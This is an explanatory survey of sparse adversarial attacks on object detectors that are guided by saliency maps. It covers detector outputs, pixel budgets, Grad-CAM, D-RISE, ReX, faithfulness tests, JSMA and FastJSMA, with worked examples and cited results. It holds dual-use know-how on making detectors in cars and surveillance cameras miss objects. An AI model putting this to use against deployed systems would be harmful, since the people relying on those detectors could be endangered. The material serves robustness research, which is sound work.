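# Saliency-guided sparse adversarial attacks on object detectors and their transfer between models

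## What does it mean to fool an object detector by changing a few pixels?

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes around the objects it finds, each with a class label such as "person" or "bus" and a confidence score. Self-driving cars, robots and surveillance cameras use them. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input that makes a model fail. In a sparse attack, the attacker may change only a few pixels, but can change each one as much as they like, so the choice of pixels matters a great deal. One way to choose them is to compute a saliency map, which scores each image position by how much it affects the detector's output, and then change the positions with the highest scores. The attack transfers if the altered image also fools a second detector that wasn't used to make it.

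These ideas rarely appear together. Much of the work on sparse attacks concerns image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and most attacks on detectors limit the size of the changes rather than their number. So it helps to check whether each attack was sparse, whether a saliency map guided it, whether it targeted a detector, and whether the finished image was tested on another model.

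### From image to boxes

When a detector processes a street photograph with one pedestrian in it, its first layers, called the backbone, turn the image into coarse grids of numbers called feature maps. The model then predicts boxes from the positions on those grids. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current detector whose dense output holds 8,400 candidate boxes per image. Each candidate has four numbers that place the box and one score per class, which makes 84 numbers for the 80 classes of COCO, the usual benchmark dataset. Most candidates cover road or sky and score close to zero, but a cluster of them will cover the pedestrian, each in a slightly different position.

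How the score comes about depends on the model. The original YOLO ("You Only Look Once") typically divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid and made each cell responsible for objects whose centre fell inside it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives its confidence score as a product:

$$P(\text{class}\mid\text{object}) \times P(\text{object}) \times \text{IoU}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes overlap by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Two 100 × 100 boxes, one shifted sideways by 50 pixels, share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third. The IoU in the formula compares the predicted box with the true one. The true box is unknown when the detector is in use, so the network outputs an estimate of the last two factors. An attacker can suppress the box by driving any factor towards zero.

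The detector must now reduce the cluster to one box. It discards every candidate below a confidence threshold and then applies non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats with what remains. In a small face-finding example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), NMS reduces 60 raw detections above the threshold to 2, one exactly on a face's centre and the other within a couple of pixels. The IoU limit in that code is 0.3, so the two shifted boxes above would count as duplicates.

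One-stage detectors, such as YOLO, SSD and RetinaNet, do all this in a single pass. Two-stage detectors split the work. In *Faster R-CNN* (2015), the standard example, a region proposal network first scores a set of reference boxes, called anchors, only on whether they contain any object. A second network then classifies the most promising regions and adjusts their edges. By default, there are nine anchors (three sizes in each of three shapes) at each of roughly 2,400 positions, or about 21,600 in total.

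Transformer detectors do not use anchors. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, the first prominent one. DETR combines the image features with a fixed number of learned vectors called object queries, and each query outputs either one labelled box or "no object". Training matches each real object to exactly one query, so the model learns not to report the same object twice and does not need NMS. The detector families overlap. Some authors count DETR as one-stage because it predicts objects directly, and YOLO26 has two outputs, the default of which also needs no NMS and gives at most 300 boxes.

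### Keeping score

The standard measure of a detector's accuracy is mean average precision, or mAP. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall but reduces precision. Average precision (AP) summarises that trade-off for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes.

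A predicted box counts as correct if its label is correct and its IoU with the true box exceeds a threshold. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the COCO metric, which takes precision at 101 recall levels and averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A 100 × 100 pixel box shifted 20 pixels sideways from the true box has an IoU of two thirds, so it passes four of the ten thresholds. The five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5 on this strict metric.

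Attackers try to lower mAP, but a drop in mAP does not show which kind of error the detector made. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by outcome. In a vanishing attack, the detector misses objects. In a mislabelling attack, it finds them but gives them the wrong class, and in a fabrication attack, it reports objects that do not exist. Some attacks aim at no particular error, and a few have more unusual goals, such as shifting the boxes or giving NMS so many false candidates that the detector slows down.

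Many papers therefore report a success rate instead, but they define success differently. Winter and colleagues mention one mislabelling attack that requires a box with the wrong label at an IoU above 0.3, and a vanishing attack that counts an object as still detected if a box overlaps it by more than 0.5 and exceeds a confidence threshold chosen separately for each detector. Success rate and AP can also give conflicting results for the same image. AP depends on how the boxes rank across all confidence thresholds, so if an attack lowers every score by the same factor, objects can drop out of the detector's visible output while AP hardly changes.

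### Why one object is hard to erase

A classifier gives one answer per image, so an attacker has only one answer to change. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the best one and deletes the others. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) explains that if an attack suppresses the best box on a person, NMS simply picks another, so the attacker has to suppress every overlapping candidate at once, and there may be hundreds or thousands. *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018) similarly notes that if a detector proposed only one box, attacking it would be the same problem as attacking a classifier.

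*Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection* (2021) describes attacks on CenterNet, an anchor-free detector that finds objects by their centre points. Even after the attack had pushed every detecting position into a wrong class, CenterNet still detected the objects, because neighbouring positions that had not previously produced detections now did. The paper calls these "runner-up pixels" and adds them to the attack's targets.

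In *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection*, Bao (2020) attacked detectors under a tight limit on the number of changed pixels. For the one-stage YOLOv4, it was enough to minimise the highest object confidence anywhere in the image, because no detections remain once that falls below the threshold. The same approach rarely worked on Faster R-CNN, which typically produced more than 100,000 proposals in Bao's setup, over ten times as many as YOLOv4. For that model, Bao instead lowered the average confidence over all boxes to erase as many as possible.

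A detector's backup candidate boxes do not always protect it against small changes. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) found that fooling a detector took quite large disruptions to the pattern on the object, but this has not held up as a general rule. In *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues made DETR miss a woman by changing 2% of the pixels in her area of the image, while it still detected the other objects. Their attack was sparse and white-box, and it was guided by object outlines, not a saliency map. Such small changes likely work because overlapping boxes draw on the same feature maps, so one well-placed change can lower many scores together.

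### Three ways to measure a change

Write δ for the difference between the attacked image and the clean one. Three norms are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. Suppose we have a grey image of 3 × 3 pixels, each with the value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and we change it in two ways.

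| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to all nine pixels | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Add 30 to one pixel, subtract 40 from another | 2 | 50 | 40 |

A dense attack may change every pixel, but usually only slightly, while a sparse attack changes only a few. An L∞ limit of 2 allows a change of up to 2 in every pixel, whereas an L0 limit of 2 allows changes of any size in at most two pixels. L0 therefore doesn't measure how visible a change is, and judging that requires perceptual measures.

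The limit on L0 is the pixel budget, and papers count it in different ways. A colour pixel has three values, and Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) count these values rather than pixels in *RLGPA*, a sparse attack on classifiers. As a share of the image, the two counts agree if the attack changes all three colours at each chosen pixel, but differ if it changes only the red. Papers also measure the budget against different areas. Bao allows 2% of the whole image, which is 5,000 pixels in a 500 × 500 picture. Zhang and colleagues report changing less than 5% of the object's own area in their white-box tests. If the object fills a tenth of the same picture, 5% of its area is 1,250 pixels, a quarter of Bao's budget.

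Printed patches differ from both. A patch is a solid block of new pixels, usually easy to see, that an attacker can print and hang on a wall or wear. It has to keep working as distance, lighting and camera change, which a scatter of single altered pixels is unlikely to do. Within a digital image, a small enough patch is also sparse in the L0 sense. But the attacker has normally fixed its shape in advance, and often its position on the object too, so most of the choice of which pixels to change has already been made.

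### Where to change and what to change it to

A sparse attack comes down to two choices. One is a mask M, a grid the size of the image with a 1 at every position to change and a 0 elsewhere. The other is a grid P of new values. With I for the clean image and ⊙ for multiplication position by position, Bao writes the attacked image as

$$I \odot (1-M) + P \odot M$$

The first term keeps the original wherever M is 0, and the second inserts the new value wherever M is 1. For the sparse change in the table, with the altered pixels at the top left and in the centre:

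$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{attacked image}=\begin{pmatrix}130&100&100\\100&60&100\\100&100&100\end{pmatrix}$$

Other papers add a perturbation δ = t ⊙ M to the image, which is equivalent when t = P − I. The pixel budget restricts only M, and P can contain any legal pixel values.

With M fixed, finding P is routine for an attacker who has the detector's gradients, who can repeatedly adjust P's values in the direction that lowers the confidence scores. Finding M is harder because its entries can only be 0 or 1, so the attacker can't adjust them in small steps by following a gradient. The attacker also can't settle M for good before finding P, because how good a position is depends on the value that will go there and on which other positions are in the mask.

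Trying every mask is practical only for tiny images. The 3 × 3 image has 36 possible two-pixel masks, but for a 500 × 500 image with Bao's budget of 5,000 pixels, the number of possible masks has more than 10,000 digits. Zhang and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case and stays fast as the image grows.

Attackers use approximate methods to choose which pixels to change. *Sparse-PGD* (2024), written for classifiers, replaces the 0-or-1 mask that marks these pixels with a continuous version that gradients can update, and projects it back to an allowed 0-or-1 mask before each use. Zhou and colleagues start from an image that already fools the model and restore pixels in groups for as long as the image still fools the model. Bao drew crosses through the centres of the objects by hand, and suggested that saliency maps might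 work better.

A saliency map, from Grad-CAM or another method, simplifies the search for pixels to change because an attack can score every position and take the top 5,000. This doesn't guarantee the most damaging set. Pixels that matter little individually may matter a great deal together, and the positions a detector relies on need not be those where new values do the most damage.

### What the attacker can see, and what counts as transfer

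In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's weights and gradients. In a query attack, they can only submit images and see the output. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, 2025) considers two cases for detectors, one where the attacker sees only the boxes and labels and one where they also see the confidence scores. With scores, the attacker can tell that a change helped if, for example, a score drops from 0.9 to 0.7. Without them, the attacker may not see the effect of a useful change until the box moves, changes its label or disappears.

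In the transfer setting, the attacker uses one model, the surrogate detector, to build the image and then gives it unchanged to another, the target detector. Papers use "black-box" for both query attacks and transfer attacks, so the term alone does not identify which kind of attack a result is about.

Wide applicability is different from transfer, and neither implies the other. A method is widely applicable if anyone can rerun it from scratch on any detector, while an image transfers if it was built on one detector and also fools another. Navaratnarajah calls the attacks in *Out-of-the-box* "architecture-agnostic". A method that needs only a detector's outputs can run against any architecture, but that alone doesn't show that its images transfer. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) reports that its attack "generalizes" from DETR to DINO, a later transformer detector with a different attention mechanism.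 This also means that the method extends to both detectors, not that one image fools both.

DAG, an early attack, works on the region proposals of Faster R-CNN. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) points out that DAG cannot run on one-stage detectors because they have no proposals. However, the images it produces can still be tested on a one-stage detector such as YOLO. Winter and colleagues make this point about narrowly applicable attacks in general.

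A real transfer test produces a grid, with the models used to make the images down one side and the models tested on them along the other. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports one, in which the attacks transferred mainly between models with similar architectures or the same type of backbone. Wu and colleagues report another, for patches placed over people. A patch trained on the one-stage YOLOv2 cut the AP for "person" on a version of Faster R-CNN from 82.2 to 21.5. A plain grey patch cut it to 50.0, so a little over half of the drop came from covering people up.

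## How is a saliency map made for a detector?

An attacker who has the detector's weights can compute a saliency map from gradients or feature maps. Without the weights, the attacker can hide parts of the image and check whether the detector still finds the object. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers, which have an obvious output to explain, and some of them give odd results on detectors.

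### Input gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest map is the input gradient, the derivative of a detector score with respect to each pixel value. Each pixel has three colour values, and the map usually keeps the largest absolute derivative of the three. This gives one value per pixel, so the map has the same resolution as the image. But a derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and a sparse attack makes large changes. Turning a black pixel white can change the score a lot even where the derivative is close to zero.

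Grad-CAM, the best-known class activation map, works on feature maps instead of pixels. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map in a chosen layer, $Z$ the number of positions in it, and $y^c$ the score for class $c$. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, write the method as:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{Grad-CAM}^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

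The first formula gives each feature map a weight, which is its average gradient. The second adds up the maps with those weights, and ReLU sets negative totals to zero. Suppose a layer has two 2 × 2 feature maps with these values and gradients:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.6&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.1&-0.4\\-0.2&-0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

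The gradients average 0.5 for the first map and −0.25 for the second, so

$$0.5A^1-0.25A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\;\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The last step is to stretch this grid to the size of the image. In the resulting map, the top-left quarter is the most important and the right half is zero. The right half also affects the class score, but ReLU removes that effect from the map. The second feature counts against the class there, so an attacker could lower the score further by strengthening it.

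### Which box, and which score?

On a classifier, $y^c$ is the score of the class in question. A detector outputs many numbers for each candidate box, and a gradient method can only explain one number at a time, so whoever makes the map has to choose one. It might be the class score of the box that survives non-maximum suppression, or the position of that box's left edge. For a vanishing attack, a sum over all the candidates on the object may be a better choice, because the attack has to suppress all of them.

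Choosing a single box does not make Grad-CAM specific to that box. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, applied it to individual people found by the one-stage detector YOLOv3, and the maps lit up every object of a similar category. The averaging step explains why. Suppose two pedestrians stand in opposite corners and activate the same feature, while the score of the first pedestrian's box depends only on the top-left cell:

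$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The average gradient is 0.2, so Grad-CAM gives both pedestrians 0.8, even though the second has no effect on the score. *ODAM* (2023) makes maps for single detections and avoids this error by multiplying each feature value by the gradient at the same position. In the example, the first pedestrian would get 3.2 and the second 0. ODAM works on one-stage and two-stage detectors.

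For transformer detectors, a saliency map can also come from attention weights. In DETR, each object query produces at most one box, and the query's attention weights show how much it draws on each part of the image. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) combines these weights across the decoder's layers into one map per object. The method needs no gradients and took under 0.08 seconds per object on COCO, compared with 0.16 to 0.25 seconds for Grad-CAM and ODAM.

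### Eigen-CAM

Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, leave out the score altogether. Their method treats each position as a list of numbers, one from each feature map, and finds the direction that accounts for most of the variation in those lists, called the first principal component. Each position's value along that direction becomes its saliency. Applied to the two feature maps in the Grad-CAM example, without first subtracting the averages, this gives roughly

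$$\begin{pmatrix}1.6&3.7\\2.6&4.1\end{pmatrix}$$

Eigen-CAM ranks the top-left cell last, whereas Grad-CAM ranked it first. The second feature is the stronger of the two, and Eigen-CAM doesn't account for the fact that it counts against the class. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes that the map doesn't reflect the contribution to the class prediction.

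In an example in *CAManim* (2023), Eigen-CAM highlighted the dog in a picture of a cat and a dog, although the user had asked about the cat. The paper found that the method performs well on images with a single subject. When Eigen-CAM is used on a detector, nobody needs to choose a box, but a street with ten pedestrians gets one map for all of them. The map shows where the features are strong, which may not be where a particular detection comes from.

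### D-RISE: hide parts of the image at random

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced a method for classifiers that needs only the model's outputs. It hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records the class probability each time. D-RISE, the detector version by Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, has to decide in addition whether a box found in the masked image is still the same detection. It compares the target detection $t$ with each candidate $j$ using

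$$s(t,j)=\text{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\times\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|}\times O_j$$

where $L$ is the box, $P$ the list of class probabilities and $O$ the objectness score, meaning the estimated probability that the box contains any object. The middle term equals 1 when the two lists of probabilities are proportional. If a candidate overlaps the target with an IoU of 0.8, has a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5, its score is 0.36. Multiplying the three means that a low value on any of them gives a low total. For detectors without an objectness score, such as Faster R-CNN, the last term drops out.

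The best score among all candidates becomes the weight $w_i$ of mask $M_i$, and the saliency map is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i M_i$. A pixel scores highly if the detection tends to remain when that pixel is visible. The target can be any box, including one around an object that the detector missed. Gradient methods cannot explain a missed object because there is no output to differentiate.

D-RISE maps often extend beyond the box. Petsiuk and colleagues found that ski poles helped a detector find skis, and that the area above a sink, where the tap usually is, helped it find the sink. The method is slow. With 5,000 masks, it took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN, although one run covers every object in the image. The map also depends on the settings, so one object can have several explanations, as *G-CAME* (2023) points out.

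### ReX: find a set of pixels that is enough

ReX also masks the image and looks only at outputs, but it looks for a set of pixels that is enough on its own. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define this set for a classifier $f$. Let $M_S$ be a mask with a 1 at every pixel in the set $S$, and let $b$ be a neutral fill value such as zero. Then $S$ is a minimal sufficient pixel set if

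$$f\big(I\odot M_S+b\odot(1-M_S)\big)=f(I)$$

and no smaller set inside $S$ also satisfies this. For a detector, the condition is that the same detection comes back, and Navaratnarajah uses a version of ReX that takes the box into account for the attack BlackCAtt. "Minimal" means that no pixel in the set is superfluous. An image can have several such sets, of different sizes.

ReX first ranks the pixels by causal responsibility. A part of the image has responsibility $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of parts in the smallest sufficient set that contains it. In the example in *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that is sufficient alone has responsibility 1, while each part of a set of five has responsibility 1/5. A part that contributes nothing has responsibility 0.

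To compute this, the program cuts the image at random into four rectangles and tests every combination of them. That takes 14 masked images, because the result for the whole image is already known. It then cuts each rectangle that mattered into four and continues until the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels. One unlucky cut can distort the result, so ReX repeats the procedure from 20 random starting cuts and averages the scores. Finally, it starts with a fully masked image and uncovers pixels from the highest score down until the original label returns.

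Finding an exactly minimal set is intractable, so the result is an approximation. In Chockler and colleagues' experiments, these sets covered about 3% to 4% of the image on average for two convolutional classifiers, and 14% to 22% for a vision transformer. Almost every masked image that ReX creates is unlike the training data, according to *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), so the size of a set partly reflects how well a model handles such images.

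### Resolution

A sparse attack needs a ranking of individual pixels, and many saliency maps are too coarse to provide one. Suppose a detector takes a 640 × 640 image and its last feature map is 20 × 20. Each cell of the feature map covers 32 × 32, or 1,024, pixels. A pixel budget of 0.5% is 2,048 pixels, or two cells. A saliency map made from this feature map can pick out the two cells but can't rank the pixels within them.

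Software usually interpolates between cells when enlarging the map, which makes it look smooth and hides its low resolution. Neighbouring pixels then have slightly different scores, but only because they lie at different distances from the cell centres. An attacker who takes the top 2,048 pixels of the smooth map will typically get a rounded blob at its highest peak, even if the detector relies on a thin edge running through that area.

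Finer feature maps help to some extent. YOLO26's 8,400 candidates correspond to the cells of three grids, which are 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20. Each cell of the finest grid covers 64 pixels, so the same budget fills 32 cells. However, YOLO detectors use this grid mainly for small objects, so it may contribute little to a large object's score.

D-RISE has a similar limit. Its usual masks start as 16 × 16 grids, so each cell on this image would cover 1,600 pixels (40 × 40). Randomly shifting the grid blurs the cell borders but doesn't isolate single pixels, and a finer grid needs more masks to give a stable map. ReX gets down to pieces of under 10 pixels but needs many more runs of the model. Only the input gradient scores every pixel separately.

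### Testing whether a map is faithful

A map is faithful if it highlights what the model uses. The two usual tests of faithfulness come from the RISE paper. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the model's score after each removal. A good ranking makes the score drop quickly, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with an empty image and adds pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. For detectors, the score is typically either the D-RISE similarity or the class confidence and IoU measured separately.

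*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) ran both tests on 1,000 COCO detections for each of two detectors. Grad-CAM++ in the table is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights positions separately. VX-CODE is the paper's own method. It adds or removes one image patch at a time, always choosing the patch that changes the detection most, given those already chosen.

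| Map | DETR, deletion (lower is better) | DETR, insertion (higher is better) | Faster R-CNN, deletion | Faster R-CNN, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.311 | 0.535 | 0.293 | 0.648 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.154 | 0.794 | 0.166 | 0.860 |
| ODAM | 0.150 | 0.659 | 0.148 | 0.854 |
| D-RISE | 0.149 | 0.839 | 0.152 | 0.867 |
| VX-CODE | 0.053 | 0.904 | 0.072 | 0.912 |

VX-CODE's lead is less impressive because at each step the method optimises the score that the test measures. It also uses separate rankings for the deletion and insertion tests, while the other methods use one map for both. Grad-CAM's last place is more informative. Xiang and colleagues tested five DETR-type detectors on COCO, and Grad-CAM had the worst class-confidence results on all five in both tests.

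The choice of detector can matter more than the choice of saliency method. On Deformable DETR, the four methods other than Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ all had deletion areas between 0.31 and 0.33 for class confidence. On the original DETR, the best of the six methods had a deletion area of 0.73. Grad-CAM had 0.97, so removing its top-ranked pixels hardly lowered the confidence until almost the whole image was gone.

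None of these comparisons includes a random ranking, so it is hard to tell how much a map contributes, because removing pixels in any order eventually destroys a detection. In a test on a sign-language classifier, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion area of 0.211 for a random ranking, 0.110 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.081 for Grad-CAM. Both maps did better than the random ranking, but Grad-CAM did better than Grad-CAM++, the reverse of the detector tests. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) studied a classifier that recognises AI-made images and found that only eight of seventeen maps were clearly better than random.

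Another kind of test changes the model instead of the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some saliency methods for classifiers do not depend on the model or its training data, so their maps can look convincing while explaining nothing. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) replied that some of these failures may come from the tasks used in the experiments. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) repeated the checks on three detectors with several gradient methods. Whether a map passed depended more on the detector than on the method, and EfficientDet-D0 did best. D-RISE passed a check of this kind, since its maps became unintelligible when Petsiuk and colleagues randomised the detector's weights.

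Another test of D-RISE used a YOLOv3 model trained on images in which every fire hydrant's box had a coloured dot at one corner. When the dot was moved and caused a false detection, the D-RISE map highlighted it. Grad-CAM maps, by contrast, can be misleading. Piland and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers so that their Grad-CAM maps shifted to meaningless regions, such as the image borders, while their accuracy held up. Some attacks on detectors target a relevance map directly, altering the image until the map changes.

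### Are the explaining pixels the best ones to attack?

An image can contain several separate sets of pixels that are each enough for a classifier to recognise the object. In a starfish photograph from Chockler and colleagues' experiments, ReX found four such sets, so completely destroying one leaves the other three. The map scored very well on insertion, at 0.97, but its deletion area was fairly high, at 0.32, because the evidence took a long time to remove. Chockler and colleagues conclude that deletion is a poor measure of an explanation, but the deletion result is the one that matters to an attacker, who has to delete or alter pixels.

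*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) distinguishes sufficient sets of pixels from necessary ones. A set is sufficient if the model's answer stays the same when everything else is masked, and necessary if the answer changes when only that set is masked. The paper also discusses contrastive explanations, whose definition is very close to that of a sparse attack. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of pixels for which some choice of new values changes the answer while the rest of the image stays the same.

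The best set of pixels to attack may be much smaller than a sufficient set. Suppose that hiding pixels can only weaken a detection. The detection then disappears once the attack hides one pixel in every minimal sufficient set, because each of these sets needs all its pixels. If the starfish had only those four sets, hiding four pixels, one from each set, would be enough. An attacker following a map of high-responsibility pixels would instead use the whole budget in the middle of one set.

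Real models are less orderly than this, because some pixels count against the correct answer. Kelly and Chockler had a set of pixels sufficient for the label "ladybug", but uncovering a few more pixels of the same photograph changed the label to "newt". An attacker might therefore succeed by strengthening such pixels without touching the sufficient set. These experiments were on classifiers, but Yamauchi and colleagues saw a similar split on the detector DETR. VX-CODE selected patches of both a surfboard and the sea around it to restore the board's detection from an empty image, but only patches of the board to destroy the detection.

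Saliency maps can still be useful to an attacker. The deletion tests show that removing highly ranked pixels can destroy a detection quickly, at least with the better maps. But masking is only one way to change a pixel, and crude changes to the right pixels often fail. When Navaratnarajah applied simple one-step changes such as blur and noise to the part of a minimal sufficient set inside the box, YOLO lost the detection in only 7.8% of cases, and the transformer detector RT-DETR in 0.1%.

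A saliency map that looks poor as an explanation may work about as well as a good one for choosing pixels to attack. In Petsiuk and colleagues' tests on YOLOv3, the highest point of the D-RISE map fell inside the object's box 97% of the time, compared with 73% for input gradients. D-RISE also did better on insertion, scoring 0.562 against 0.456. On deletion, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.044 for D-RISE and 0.046 for gradients. An attacker with the model's weights can compute the gradient in a single backward pass.

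## How do attacks turn a saliency map into a choice of pixels?

### Mask, ranking or weight

An attack needs a rule for turning a saliency map's scores into pixel changes. Suppose a map gives four pixels the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. An attacker can use the map as a mask, so that a threshold of 0.5 allows changes to only the first two pixels. They can use it as a ranking, changing the 0.9 pixel first and working down until the model fails or the pixel budget runs out. Or they can use the scores as weights and multiply each pixel's change by its score, which turns a step of 10 into steps of 9, 6, 2 and 0.

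Ranking pixels by saliency suits a sparse attack best, because the attacker can stop after any number of pixels. Using the map as a mask only keeps the changes inside a region, and if that region is a bus filling half the picture, half the pixels may still change. Using the map as a weight usually leaves the attack dense, since few positions in a real map score exactly zero. *MS-GAGA* (2025), an attack on models that recognise AI-made images, weights each step by the absolute input gradient of a surrogate model.

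The first four attacks discussed here, JSMA, FastJSMA, Saliency Attack and GreedyPixel, target classifiers, and their success rates may not hold for object detectors.

### JSMA: which pixels help one class and hurt the rest?

Papernot and colleagues introduced the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), the starting point for this family of attacks, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). JSMA is a sparse, white-box attack. The attacker picks a wrong class, called the target class, and looks for pixels where a change would raise that class's score and lower the total score of the other classes.

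The Jacobian is a table with one row per class and one column per pixel. Each entry is a derivative, $\partial F_j/\partial x_i$, which tells the attacker how fast the score of class $j$ changes as pixel $i$ gets brighter. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the saliency of pixel $i$ for target class $t$ as:

$$S_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}<0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}>0\\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\Big|\displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\Big| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

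Suppose a classifier correctly sees a cat in a four-pixel image, and the attacker wants it to answer "dog":

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (target) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Cat | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Bird | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Cat and bird together | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Saliency | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

Pixel 3 has the largest effect on "dog", but brightening it also raises the other classes, so its saliency is zero. JSMA picks pixel 2 instead. Darkening pixel 4 would also help the attack, because it raises "dog" and lowers the total for the other two classes. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes a second map for such pixels, with the signs reversed, where pixel 4 would have a saliency of 0.08. After changing a pixel, the attack removes it from the search and computes a new map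 for the altered image.

The second factor in the formula adds information only when the attack uses the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities, as in the table. Probabilities add up to 1, so if the attack used them instead, the other classes together would lose exactly what "dog" gains, and the saliency would just be the square of the derivative for "dog".

JSMA reached the chosen wrong class 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the input features on average.

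### FastJSMA: a cheaper ranking

JSMA is slow largely because it normally scores pixels in pairs. A 32 × 32 image has about 520,000 pairs, and a 224 × 224 image has about 1.26 billion. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that JSMA could not run on the larger size because the graphics card ran out of memory. But a pair can be useful even if one of its pixels is not. Pixels 2 and 3 together have a derivative of 0.9 for "dog" and −0.2 for the other classes, so the pair has a saliency of 0.18, although pixel 3 alone has none.

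FastJSMA scores single pixels and replaces the Jacobian with two gradients. To get each one, the program alters the model's output to make a false label and computes the gradient of the loss between output and label. The first false label lowers the current class by 1 and can raise one chosen alternative by $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of classes. The second lowers the current class by 1 and raises every other class by 1. If $g^-$ and $g^+$ are the two gradients, the pixel scores are:

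$$G=N\,\frac{g^-}{\text{mean}|g^-|}+\frac{g^+}{\text{mean}|g^+|}$$

With ten classes, the gradient that suppresses the current class counts ten times as much as the gradient that promotes the alternative class. The attack ignores pixels below a saliency threshold and changes one remaining pixel at a time. It tries the most likely wrong classes in turn as the alternative and stops at the first success.

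Gao and colleagues let each method change 8 pixels (0.78%) in a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image. Their baseline was non-targeted JSMA, a variant from *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) that succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class.

| How the attack chose its pixels | Success rate | Time per image (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.55% | 3 |
| FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 |
| JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 |
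| JSMA weighted by class probabilities | 51.56% | 8,641 |

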